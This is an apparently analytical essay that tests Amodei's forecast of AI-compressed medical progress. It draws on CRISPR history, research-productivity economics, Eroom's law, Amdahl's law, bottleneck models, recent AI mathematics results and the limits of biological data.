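### The 25 years before CRISPR

Amodei also argues that people could have made many discoveries years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. He says it had been known since the 1980s, but people took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.

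The dates are right, but for much of that time biologists did not know what they had found. In 1987 researchers at Osaka University noticed unusual repeated sequences in the DNA of the bacterium *E. coli* and could not say what they were for. In 2005 the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica and two other groups reported that the stretches between such repeats matched the DNA of viruses, as if the bacteria kept a record of past infections. Experiments at the food company Danisco confirmed in 2007 that the system protects bacteria against viruses. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier published their landmark paper on CRISPR-Cas9 in 2012. A year later, according to UCSF's *How Jennifer Doudna’s Life Has Changed Since Discovering CRISPR 10 Years Ago* (2022), Doudna was looking at the results of an experiment that used CRISPR-Cas9 on the blood cells of a patient with sickle cell disease.

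For much of the first 18 years, researchers lacked the data they needed. The clue was a match between bacterial and viral DNA, but in 1987 the databases held very little viral DNA to match, so even a genius would have had almost no evidence to work with. Nobody had sequenced the complete genome of any free-living organism until 1995.

The later years fit Amodei's argument better. Mojica saw the match in 2003, and several journals turned his paper down before one published it. An AI that compared every unexplained sequence with every new database entry might have seen the match as soon as the data contained it. It might also have thought of gene editing sooner after 2007, although biologists still had to find out in the laboratory which molecules do the cutting. Better thinking could perhaps have saved five or ten of the 25 years, which is a large gain but much less than a tenfold one. Helping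 patients also took more than a discovery, and regulators did not approve the first CRISPR medicine, for sickle cell disease, until late 2023.

The delay looks more avoidable in hindsight than it was. Biologists in the 1980s had many unexplained observations, most of which never led to a technique, and they had no particular reason to pursue the repeats in *E. coli* over the others. AI could read about all of these observations cheaply, but testing them would still take money and time.

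Amodei mentions mRNA vaccines as a promising direction that the scientific community failed to support. Katalin Karikó spent years without grants while she worked on mRNA, and in 1995 her university demoted her. Her story is good evidence that discoveries arrive late, but it fits poorly with the idea that talent is scarce, because she was already working on the right problem. She lacked support, and a brilliant AI with an unfashionable idea could need it just as badly. AI might help if it were better than grant committees at recognising such ideas, or if it made them cheap enough to try without asking anyone for support.

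### Small projects and large ones

According to Amodei, successful projects are often scrappy, or afterthoughts that people did not at first consider promising, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. A simpler explanation may be that small projects are far more numerous. If there were 10,000 small projects, of which one in a thousand succeeded, and ten large ones, of which one in five succeeded, there would be ten small successes and two large ones, even though each large project was 200 times as likely to succeed. People also remember the scrappy projects that worked and forget the thousands that didn't.

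One of Amodei's own examples, genome sequencing, required large budgets. The US government launched the Human Genome Project in 1990 as a 15-year plan, and companies then spent heavily for years to make sequencing cheap. Big budgets and ingenuity have both produced major techniques, and the essay includes no count of which did so more often.

### Research that keeps getting harder

Economists have more systematic evidence about what happens when a field gets more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as the output of new ideas divided by the effective number of researchers. They found that, for the US economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing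 at the same pace.

Their medical cases show the same pattern. For drugs, they count new approvals and estimate the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. For diseases, they estimate the years of life saved by falling death rates and measure research effort by counting publications that report clinical trials.

| What they counted | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
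|---|---|---|
| New drugs, 1970 to 2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved, all cancers, 1975 to 2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer, 1975 to 2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Years of life saved, heart disease, 1968 to 2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |

Effort in drug research grew ninefold, but the number of new drugs a year less than doubled. The figures for diseases depend a lot on how effort is measured. If it includes all publications on cancer, not just those on trials, the fall in productivity shrinks from a factor of 4.8 to 1.2. Productivity in cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so research in a field may get easier for a while before it gets harder.

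These trends increase the research effort needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. In a model that Bloom and colleagues consider broadly consistent with the data, research gets harder as knowledge accumulates, so faster progress brings the harder problems sooner. Productivity in drug research fell by about 3.5 percent a year, and a century of that decline would make each new drug more than 30 times as hard to find. To make progress at ten times the old pace by the end of the decade, AI would need over 300 times today's research effort. Millions of fast AI copies might conceivably supply that much thinking, but the drug figures measure effort in money, much of which pays for experiments and trials.

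The doubling of the cost of developing a new drug every nine years is called Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Moore's law is the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Scannell and colleagues named Eroom's law in 2012, when they traced the trend back to 1950. Over 60 years, it amounts to a hundredfold fall in new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research.

Over the same period, Scannell points out, DNA sequencing, automated screening of compounds and computer-aided drug design came into wide use or became vastly cheaper. These are the kind of broad techniques that Amodei believes drive progress, and they did transform biology, but a dollar of drug research bought far fewer drugs than before. If medicine mostly follows from major techniques, as Amodei claims, he needs to explain why it followed so slowly for two generations.

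Scannell's explanation is partly that past successes make new drugs harder to develop. When the patent on a good drug expires, the drug becomes cheap but works as well as ever, so a new one has to be better to be worth paying for. He calls this the "better than the Beatles" problem. Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell* lists the other causes he named in 2012: cautious regulators, a tendency to throw money at problems, and too much faith in basic research and brute-force screening. He now puts great weight on predictive validity, which is how well laboratory tests predict what will happen in patients. The tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted this well, so researchers found good drugs and moved on. They were left with diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the tests are poor. Scannell argues that a better test generally helps more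 than being able to screen tens or even hundreds of times as many candidates.

The decline paused around 2010, and yearly approvals have since roughly doubled from the 20 to 30 that had long been normal. Scannell calls the improvement modest and notes that many of the new drugs treat rare diseases, so each helps fewer patients. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies, puts the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion and concludes that the industry is still struggling despite the recent stabilisation.

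A biotech investor blames the cost of trials for most of the trend. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* cites an estimate that only 7 percent of companies' direct spending on a new drug goes to work before human trials. It also describes a founder who offered a promising candidate to a large drug company and was told that the company already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. If that is typical, more good ideas may not produce many more medicines. Eroom's law would then not show that good ideas have become rare, but the problem for Amodei would be at least as serious.

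The same investor, who has a financial interest, still expects better drug discovery to help. Drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed, and biologics (drugs such as antibodies that living cells produce) succeed about twice as often as conventional small molecules. In these cases new techniques improved a drug's chance of success in patients, as Amodei's argument predicts.

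### More researchers or better ones

Amodei has a good reply to the productivity figures, which is that powerful AI would add the equivalent of more top scientists, not more average ones. Suppose five people in a field of 100 make all its major discoveries. If the field grows to 900 by adding people who will never make one, discoveries continue at the old rate and measured productivity falls ninefold, even though ideas are no harder to find.

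This reply only works if the number of exceptional scientists stayed roughly the same as research grew. That is hard to believe, because science has opened up since 1970 to many more women and to talented people from many more countries. If the number of exceptional scientists had grown even a third as much as the number of researchers, it would have multiplied. If greater talent led to ten times the discoveries, that growth should have had some visible effect on the figures for new drugs, though rising trial costs may have hidden it.

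A more promising version of the reply concerns how much individual scientists have to learn. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Ben Jones's finding that inventors were getting their first patent later in life and that research teams were growing. He argued that people need more and more training to reach the edge of what is known. An AI that had read the whole literature would not need this training, and neither would its copies. If the burden of learning explains much of the decline, AI could reverse it, which no amount of hiring could do. AI's knowledge would help less with poor laboratory tests or expensive trials.

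### The argument for fixing the laboratory first

Biologists who replied to Amodei tended to share his hopes but doubted that a lack of intelligence was the main obstacle. The fullest reply was Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, published in November 2024. McCarty, a founding editor of the science publisher Asimov Press, calls the vision inspiring. He agrees that broadly useful tools matter most and that slow experiments and the complexity of cells hold biology back. But he thinks Amodei says too little about the tools needed first, because many of the limits are physical rather than computational.

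McCarty's simplest example is putting a plant gene into *E. coli*. Nobody can reliably predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein from it, so somebody has to try. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe in the world, yet biologists still don't know what hundreds of its genes do. McCarty argues that even a very intelligent AI would lack the facts to reason from. He would therefore start with faster experiments and better measurements, then use the data to train more capable AI, perhaps including a "virtual cell" on which scientists could experiment by computer.

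He suggests several ways to begin. Many experiments have to wait for *E. coli* to copy DNA. It divides every 20 minutes at best, so one option is to use *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that divides in under ten. Another is to lower the price of making DNA. The price of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, but the price of making DNA fell only from about $20 a letter to $0.10, and it has stopped falling since 2020. The DNA for a protein of 1,000 amino acids has 3,000 letters and costs about $300. AI may design ten times as many proteins, but a laboratory would have to pay ten times as much for DNA to test them all.

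McCarty concludes that people could remove these obstacles without AI, though they would probably do it faster with AI. He and Amodei disagree about how much of invention consists of thinking, but here their views are closer than they seem. A cheaper way to make DNA would fit on Amodei's list of major discoveries, and Amodei also expects AI to find ways around physical limits over time.

A story McCarty quotes from Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, shows why that is hard to settle. One of Rodriques's projects kept failing, and his laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. The delay could be evidence for either side. A cleverer scientist might have suspected the gasket in the first week, or the decisive step might have been looking into the dish and noticing an oily film, which Rodriques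 thinks a robot would have to do before people could leave the laboratory.

McCarty also doubts that biology's biggest problems are technical. He mentions a flood-resistant rice that some Asian farmers could not get at first because others refused to trade with their caste. Amodei is more hopeful about medicine. He thinks new treatments are slow to develop but usually reach people afterward.

### AlphaFold as a proof of principle

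Amodei cites the success of AlphaFold and AlphaProteo, which he admits are narrow tools, as evidence that AI itself can provide the missing ability. After scientists had spent decades building careful physical models, these tools solved important problems much better than people had. This supports part of his argument, because it shows that computation can sometimes succeed despite the complexity of living things, and that a better method can bring enormous gains.

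However, AlphaFold did not do what the fourth premise requires of powerful AI. People chose the problem, knew what a correct answer would look like, and had many measured protein structures to train it on. AlphaFold is a major discovery by Amodei's standards, but human researchers made it, and the program does not invent the next technique. If biologists could name ten problems a year that were as well defined and had as much data, specialised tools might produce much of the tenfold increase without any general agent.

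By contrast, nobody in 1987 could have asked a program to turn the CRISPR repeats in *E. coli* into a gene editor, because nobody knew the repeats had anything to do with cutting DNA. Someone first had to notice that they were worth investigating. A system with very broad knowledge would add the most at this step, but AlphaFold's success is not evidence that such a system would notice what to investigate.

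## How slow steps limit the gain from fast ones

Even if AI could notice what is worth investigating, and Amodei is right about the value of more talent, every discovery would still have to go through experiments, trials and approval. AI may speed up some of these steps far more than others, as Amodei expects. He rejects both the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that slow experiments and social obstacles would make it nearly useless. He thinks the outcome depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task gets done when only the amount or quality of thinking increases. He compares intelligence to the pilots of an air force, who are of little use without planes.

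### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei names five things that could limit progress however much intelligence is available. Economists would call most of them complementary bottlenecks.

| Limit | Amodei's example | How intelligence might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to follow one another | Experiments in a dish that replace those on live animals |
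| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Better instruments, such as a larger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Techniques that measure or alter one part of a living system precisely |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements on trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | A better trial system, or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
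| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days, since 2^10 is 1,024. Amodei's biological example is metabolism, in which so many reactions affect one another that researchers struggle to isolate any one of them, though he doesn't claim that the body is strictly chaotic. He also describes protein data from his time as a biologist, which were plentiful but didn't include the type of cell a protein came from or its location within the cell. Better analysis could not have supplied that missing information.

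Amodei's central claim is that these limits heavily restrict what intelligence can achieve at first, but that it increasingly gets around all of them except physical laws. This is already happening on a small scale. In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan describes how Artera AI trained a model on tissue specimens from other companies' old prostate cancer trials to predict which patients will respond to a type of hormone therapy. The FDA has approved the model. Artera did not have to wait years for the patients' outcomes, because the trials had already finished.

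A way around a slow step can itself be slow to build. Before researchers can rely on a dish of cells in place of an animal, they have to show that the two produce the same results, which takes either animal experiments or good records of past ones. AI could do this quickly where the records exist, but collecting missing data could take several years of Amodei's decade. He writes that the key question is how fast all this happens and in what order, but for biology he gives a single estimate of 5 to 10 years rather than one for each limit.

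### The arithmetic of a twelve-year medicine

Computer engineers have a formula for this problem. It is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer architect who pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a program does nothing for the rest. Amdahl's law is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

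An imaginary medicine needs 5 years of discovery and laboratory work, 6 years of trials and 1 year of review. If AI speeds up only the discovery and laboratory work, the share of the total time it affects, p, is 5/12.

| What AI speeds up | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 years | 1 |
| Discovery and laboratory work, tenfold | 7.5 years | 1.6 |
| Discovery and laboratory work, without limit | 7 years | 1.7 |
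| Every step, twofold | 6 years | 2 |
| Every step, tenfold | 1.2 years | 10 |

An AI that did five years of laboratory work in an afternoon would save only six months more than one that did it in half a year. The example overstates the gain from AI, because it assumes shorter trials than average. With the trade association's averages of 9.2 years for trials and 1.3 years for review, instant laboratory work would make the whole process only 1.5 times faster.

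Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one step doesn't shorten the others. Amodei challenges this assumption by arguing that most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. If better laboratory research led to more effective drugs, it would also shorten clinical trials, and Amdahl's law would understate how much AI can speed up medical progress.

This objection is sound, but it depends on the drugs being very good. For the imaginary medicine to take about a year, Amodei's figure, AI would have to cut the laboratory work to six months, and the drug would have to be good enough to cut the seven years of trials and review to six months as well. If the drugs were only good enough to halve the trials, the total would be 4.5 years.

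### More medicines, each as slow as before

AI could also increase the number of new drugs each year without shortening the time each one takes to develop. If ten times as many projects started each year, and everything they needed also grew tenfold, ten times as many drugs would eventually come out each year.

The increase would come only after a delay, though. Suppose regulators keep approving 50 drugs a year until the first new projects finish, and then approve 500 a year. The number of drugs approved over ten years depends on how long each new project takes.

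| Time each new drug takes | Approvals in ten years | Equivalent at today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 years | 1,625 | 33 years |
| 5 years | 2,750 | 55 years |
| 3 years | 3,650 | 73 years |
| 1 year | 4,550 | 91 years |

If each drug takes 7.5 years, the decade brings well under 50 years of progress, the slow end of Amodei's forecast. Reaching 50 would require each drug to take no more than about five and a half years. Over twenty years, the 7.5-year delay would matter much less, and the same tenfold expansion would bring more than 130 years' worth of approvals. But counting approvals treats all drugs as equal, and a few excellent ones could be worth more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

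The calculation also assumes that there will be enough patients, hospitals and money for the faster pace. The review of the 200 largest drug companies put the cost of each new drug at $3.5 billion. At that rate, 50 drugs a year would cost $175 billion, and 500 would cost $1.75 trillion. Unless AI greatly reduced the cost per drug, funding would have to rise to cover the difference.

Mahajan, who works for Noetik, a company that uses AI to develop cancer therapies, blames slow progress on the cost of testing ideas rather than a shortage of them. About 95 percent of cancer drugs fail, and he would consider it a success if choosing patients better cut that to 70 percent. The success rate would then rise from 5 to 30 percent, so the same number of trials would produce six times as many drugs, although each might suit fewer patients. Mahajan has a stake in this approach, and he concedes that it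 isn't obvious that any of it has produced results yet. If he is right, a specialised model that predicts which patients will respond to a drug could do more for medicine than applying more intelligence to coming up with ideas.

### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's law, in which output depends most on whatever is scarcest. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. They found that bottlenecks could hold back growth even after a great deal of automation, but that growth could explode if AI did all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

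The simplest case has two tasks. Let A be the amount of thinking in a research programme, B the amount of testing, and Y the progress that results:

Y = 1 / (1/A + 1/B)

If A and B are both 1, progress is 0.5. Raising A alone to 10 lifts progress to 0.91, which is 1.8 times the starting level. With unlimited thinking, progress approaches 1, twice the starting level. But if A and B both rise to 10, progress rises tenfold.

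This formula fixes how well one task can make up for a lack of the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, at one half. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write the general form, which for two tasks is

Y = (A^((σ−1)/σ) + B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity. Below 1, no amount of one task can fully replace the other, but the exact value matters a great deal.

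| Elasticity (σ) | Gain from ten times the thinking | Gain from unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 512 times |

People could therefore agree on the formula and still expect very different gains from very intelligent AI, only because they disagree about σ. The middle value of σ is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They know of no good estimate of how far thinking can replace experiments in AI research, and there is probably no better one for medicine.

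A laboratory can also move money between tasks. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a model of research around Amodei's phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" and lets researchers divide a fixed budget as they like. In the two-task example with an elasticity of one half, suppose the laboratory first spends half its budget on thinking and half on testing. If AI makes thinking free, the laboratory can spend the whole budget on testing and run twice as many tests. Progress then rises fourfold, compared with twofold if spending on testing stayed the same. Moving the money helps throughput much more than latency, because it pays for more tests but can't make a five-year test finish sooner.

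In Jones's model, making machines slightly more productive also speeds up progress in proportion to their share of research spending. Machines here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. If they account for 20 percent of spending, making them 1 percent more productive speeds up progress by 0.2 percent. As machines improve, their tasks become cheaper and take up less of the budget, so each further improvement adds less. Improvements add more again when machines take on more kinds of task.

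Jones's formula also gives the share of research tasks that AI would have to take over to make progress ten times faster. If all tasks cost the same at the start and AI makes the ones it takes over free, that share is about 68 percent when the elasticity is one half. If no task can substitute for another, the formula becomes Amdahl's law and the share rises to 90 percent. The remaining tasks would include much of the work with animals and patients.

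### Whether breadth matters more than brilliance

The historical record also suggests that the number of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do them. Jones and Tonetti estimated what would have happened to American business if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but their machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. About 87 percent of the growth in productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) up to 2023 would have disappeared. The estimate depends on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks companies had automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". It also covers a whole economy, of which medicine is a small part.

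In their simulations, a few weak links can delay explosive growth for decades. If AI continues past patterns, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry, growth explodes only around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that people do. Charles Jones, who also worked on the study of research productivity by Bloom and colleagues, writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

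Critics accept much of this model but expect AI to move through the tasks sooner. In the fastest of Jones's scenarios that Bayesian Investor cites in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Assuming powerful AI, as Amodei does, removes many of the weak links that consist of thinking but leaves the physical ones, which matter most for medicine.

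Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks of medical scientists from an American occupational survey and guessed which of them AI could do by abstract reasoning alone, such as writing, coding or mathematics. Only six qualified, and only one of these was among the five most important. The tasks that did not qualify included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and running electron microscopes. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will need broad abilities before it can fully replace researchers, and that by then it will already have automated many ordinary jobs.

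Their count may make research look harder to automate than it is. They put "plan and direct studies" among the tasks that need more than reasoning, but an agent that can send messages and order supplies could do much of that work, and Amodei expects it to. Their argument implies that replacing a medical scientist would take something close to a general agent, probably with robots or people to help with the physical work, but not that curing a disease requires replacing the scientist.

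They also argue that research will not be the main source of AI's economic value, because they attribute only about 20 percent of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988 to research and development. This argument is weaker for cures, because the forecast of a compressed century is about health, and a drug that saved a million retired people would add little to output per worker.

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of an AI method from the building of useful products and people's adoption of them, and they expect the later stages to take decades. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work as well as replace the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that societies would, or should, allow many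 more experiments on people just because AI could use the results. They expect people to stay in control of AI and to apply it to one task at a time, which would leave little need for a general agent to run medical research.

Amodei partly agrees about adoption. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he predicted effects that are "extremely fast, but not instant". He gave the example of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, which large companies adopt months later than start-ups because they must consult lawyers and change permissions. If a program that anyone can install in minutes is delayed this way, a new kind of medicine will be delayed longer. But forty years is probably a poor guide to medicine. Doctors took up the Covid-19 vaccines within weeks of approval, without first having to rebuild their hospitals.

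### Mathematics as a contrast

Mathematics shows what AI can do when thinking is nearly the whole job, because proofs need no patients or cell cultures. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved in the six months to the start of December 2026, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

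More than thirty years of progress in half a year is a speed-up of at least sixtyfold, well above the twentyfold at the top of Amodei's range for biology. An older estimate also implies a large speed-up. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, so mathematicians would normally have needed about 56 years to settle 32 percent of them. The two lists of problems differ, and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own, but the order of magnitude is hard to dispute.

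In October, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model failed on about nine out of ten. Drug candidates that enter human trials fail about as often, but each failure costs far more. The paper very roughly estimates the cost of computing at $100 to $1,000 per result. Even if all 4,000 attempts had cost $1,000 each, the total would have been $4 million, or about $11,000 per result. A new drug costs about 300,000 times as much, largely because companies need years and thousands of patients to find out which candidates fail.

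The results in mathematics support Amodei's premise about talent. Able people had worked on these problems for decades but lacked the better thinking that AI supplied. The AI was fairly general. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of its results. Medicine has seen nothing comparable, as Amodei more or less acknowledged in August when he accepted that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. If the models that transformed mathematics have not transformed medicine, the obvious explanation is that medicine also needs things other than thought.

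Another possible explanation is that AI is better at mathematics than at biology. A computer can check a proof step by step, and 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete computer-checked proof. Developers can use such checks to train a model on millions of problems, rewarding it whenever it is right. Amodei told Patel that he was very confident about AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers, and that his remaining doubt was about tasks without them. One example he gave of such a task was making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, the kind on which his tenfold speed-up depends. He is almost certain that AI will succeed at such tasks too, because he already sees skills carry over from checkable tasks to others.

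Mathematicians had also stated their open problems precisely, and the facts needed to solve them were already published or could be deduced. Biologists often lack both a clear question and the facts needed to answer it, as with the CRISPR repeats in 1987.

These explanations are hard to separate, because checking an answer in medicine usually means running the slow experiment. A slow experiment therefore both delays the project and deprives the AI of quick corrections it could learn from. Software, like mathematics, allows answers to be checked without such an experiment. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that AI can move between idea and test thousands of times in software without touching the physical world, whereas drug discovery and chip-making require physical tests.

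Solving a problem also doesn't guarantee a practical benefit. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's results. He expects some once mathematicians have understood the new ideas, so human understanding is the next slow step, unless people leave that to AI as well. Amodei forecasts cures, whereas the fair medical comparison with 32 solved problems would be 32 well-supported explanations of how a disease works, each of which would still need a drug.

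### Who could relieve the bottlenecks

Slow steps make the compressed century less likely, even if agents are as clever as Amodei expects. But they are also an argument for building agents. In the twelve-year example, halving the time of every step saves more than making discovery and laboratory work instantaneous. A general agent might help enrol patients and prepare an application to a regulator, which a program that designs molecules can't do.

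Separate tools could also cover every step, as in Drexler's collection of services. An agent's advantage is that it could switch to whichever step has become the slowest. Once laboratory work takes only six months, trials make up 80 percent of the remaining time, and the most useful new tool is one for trials. Somebody has to notice this and build the tool, whereas an agent with broad skills could start work on trials the same day. But when the slow step lasts six years, spending six months building the right tool is a relatively short delay, so the agent's advantage is smaller in medicine than in a fast-moving field such as software.

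The weak links that slow AI's benefits may also make its dangers arrive sooner. A cure needs every link to work, but Charles Jones points out that breaking one can do great damage, so a bad actor could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to hack a virology laboratory.

If four of the six years of trials in the example are spent waiting for the endpoint, neither an agent nor a set of tools can bring the total below four years by being more efficient. Going lower would require a drug whose benefit shows sooner, or a surrogate endpoint that regulators accept.

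## Laboratory experiments and biological data

The twelve-year example assumed that AI could make discovery and laboratory work ten times faster. AI should face the fewest restrictions at this stage, since biologists can usually test an idea on cells in a dish without a regulator's approval. But researchers still have to wait for cells and animals to grow. Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day. A mouse is pregnant for about three weeks, and its young need another six to eight before they can breed, so producing mice with a new combination of altered genes takes months. Laboratory mice live for two or three years, so researchers could run only about two to four lifespan experiments in a row in Amodei's 5 to 10 years.

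Reasoning can't simply replace these experiments, because nobody understands biology well enough to work out the results. *Evolving Drug Discovery* (Kazimi, 2026) describes an argument over whether drug researchers should learn from the rapid progress of computer chips, as Andy Grove of Intel thought. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes the blog *In the Pipeline*, replied that people built chips from the ground up and fully understand them, whereas biology came from billions of years of evolution and is not fully understood. *Drug Discovery AI Has A Ground Truth Problem* (Hudson, 2026) quotes a guess by Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, that we know 10 to 15 percent of human biology.

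### What one biopsy leaves out

A former neuroscientist writing in Transformer, a news site about AI, argues that a brilliant AI could still lack the facts it needs, using the example of a tumour that shrinks on a drug and then starts to grow again. To find out why, a doctor takes a biopsy, a small sample of tissue. If the tumour is three centimetres across, one pass of a typical needle removes about a thousandth of it. To learn which genes are active in the cells, the laboratory has to kill them by breaking them open, so the doctor gets a detailed picture of only a few cells at one moment.

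The rest of the tumour may differ from the biopsy sample. If one cell in a hundred resists the drug and these cells are evenly spread, a sample of 100 cells will miss them all 37 percent of the time (0.99^100), while a sample of 1,000 will almost never miss them. But resistant cells may be clustered in one part of the tumour. If the needle misses that part, even measuring a million cells won't detect them. Mahajan would like several biopsies from each tumour, with a map of where every human protein is in each biopsy. He doubts that anyone could make such maps affordably today.

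The sample also doesn't show the tumour's history. The resistant cells may have been there from the start and taken over as the drug killed the others, or ordinary cells may have changed in response to the drug. In the first case, giving two drugs together from the beginning might have worked better. In the second, a drug that blocked the change might help. A single sample taken afterwards can look the same either way, in which case even a highly intelligent system couldn't tell from it which happened.

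The biopsy also leaves out the rest of the body. A breast tumour can release proteins into the blood that prepare other organs for the cancer before any of its cells arrive. Researchers can watch tumour cells evolve in a dish, but the dish has no lungs or bones for the cancer to spread to.

Better instruments can recover some of the missing data. The drug company Recursion used to dye its cells, which usually meant killing them first. According to Mahajan, it now photographs undyed cells under bright light, because its AI models did just as well without the dyes. Researchers can therefore follow the same living cells for weeks, although the pictures don't directly show which genes are active.

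### Records that don't fit together

Biologists have been running experiments for a very long time, but the resulting data may be hard for AI to learn from. Lowe, quoted in Transformer, says researchers have "piles and piles of data" but don't know how to clean it up, or even whether anyone can. A former neuroscientist learned less than ten years ago to write surgical measurements in a paper notebook.

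roserao (2025), in *Why is AI for Biology so difficult?*, gives the example of predicting how fast a particular protein carries a drug into cells at 38°C. The published evidence on such a question might be fewer than ten measurements, which dozens of researchers made over 30 years with 20 different techniques. AI could find these papers in minutes and convert the units. But if one laboratory worked at room temperature and never wrote that down, the AI could not tell whether its result differed because of the protein or the temperature.

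People disagree about how much this problem affects cancer research. According to Benzinga's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*, Simo, a former OpenAI executive who co-founded the data company ChronicleBio, is optimistic about cancer because decades of investment have produced large collections of genetic data, images and patient outcomes. McKenna (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, finds that cancer data are plentiful but lie in separate repositories that researchers often can't readily combine. They can both be right, since a hospital may have a patient's scans while a university has genetic data from the same tumour, and neither can learn much about how the two are related.

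Simo thinks the data on complex chronic diseases mostly don't exist, and that in many areas this slows progress more than regulation does. Language models work well, she says, because the internet already existed, whereas "we are missing the internet of biology." Her company, ChronicleBio, studies conditions such as POTS, in which the heart races when a person stands up. According to *Former OpenAI exec Fidji Simo discusses her battle with POTS* (Forlini, 2026), it collected 153 terabytes of data in its first year, about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5. The comparison makes the dataset seem more useful than it is, because the data come from only 709 patients, and a model that has to learn how patients differ needs more patients rather than more data about each one. The company made 890 blood draws, so at least 528 of the patients gave blood only once, and their data have the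 same gap as a single biopsy.

Simo also reports that the company has found five diseases with different biology behind the same symptoms. If that holds up in larger groups, it could explain why some drugs fail in trials, since a drug that helps one of the five groups may look useless when tested on all of them together. Simo has a commercial interest in the view that data are scarce, but her example doesn't depend on that interest, because no AI could have sorted these patients by their biology until somebody had measured it.

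### How AlphaFold succeeded

AlphaFold is the best example of what a specialised tool can do with good data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but measuring the shape of a single protein could take a doctoral student years. Biologists had known since the 1960s that the order largely determines the shape, so in principle a program could predict the shape from the order.

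The data came from the Protein Data Bank, an archive founded in 1971. Journals began requiring researchers to deposit their structures there in a standard format. The archive now holds about 240,000 experimental structures, according to the University of Sussex's *The right questions for AI in biological research*. In the same piece, John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, praises the archive's strict quality control. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, replacing them all would cost about $24 billion.

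The required output was clear too. A program had to give the position of each part of the protein in space, and there was usually one right answer.

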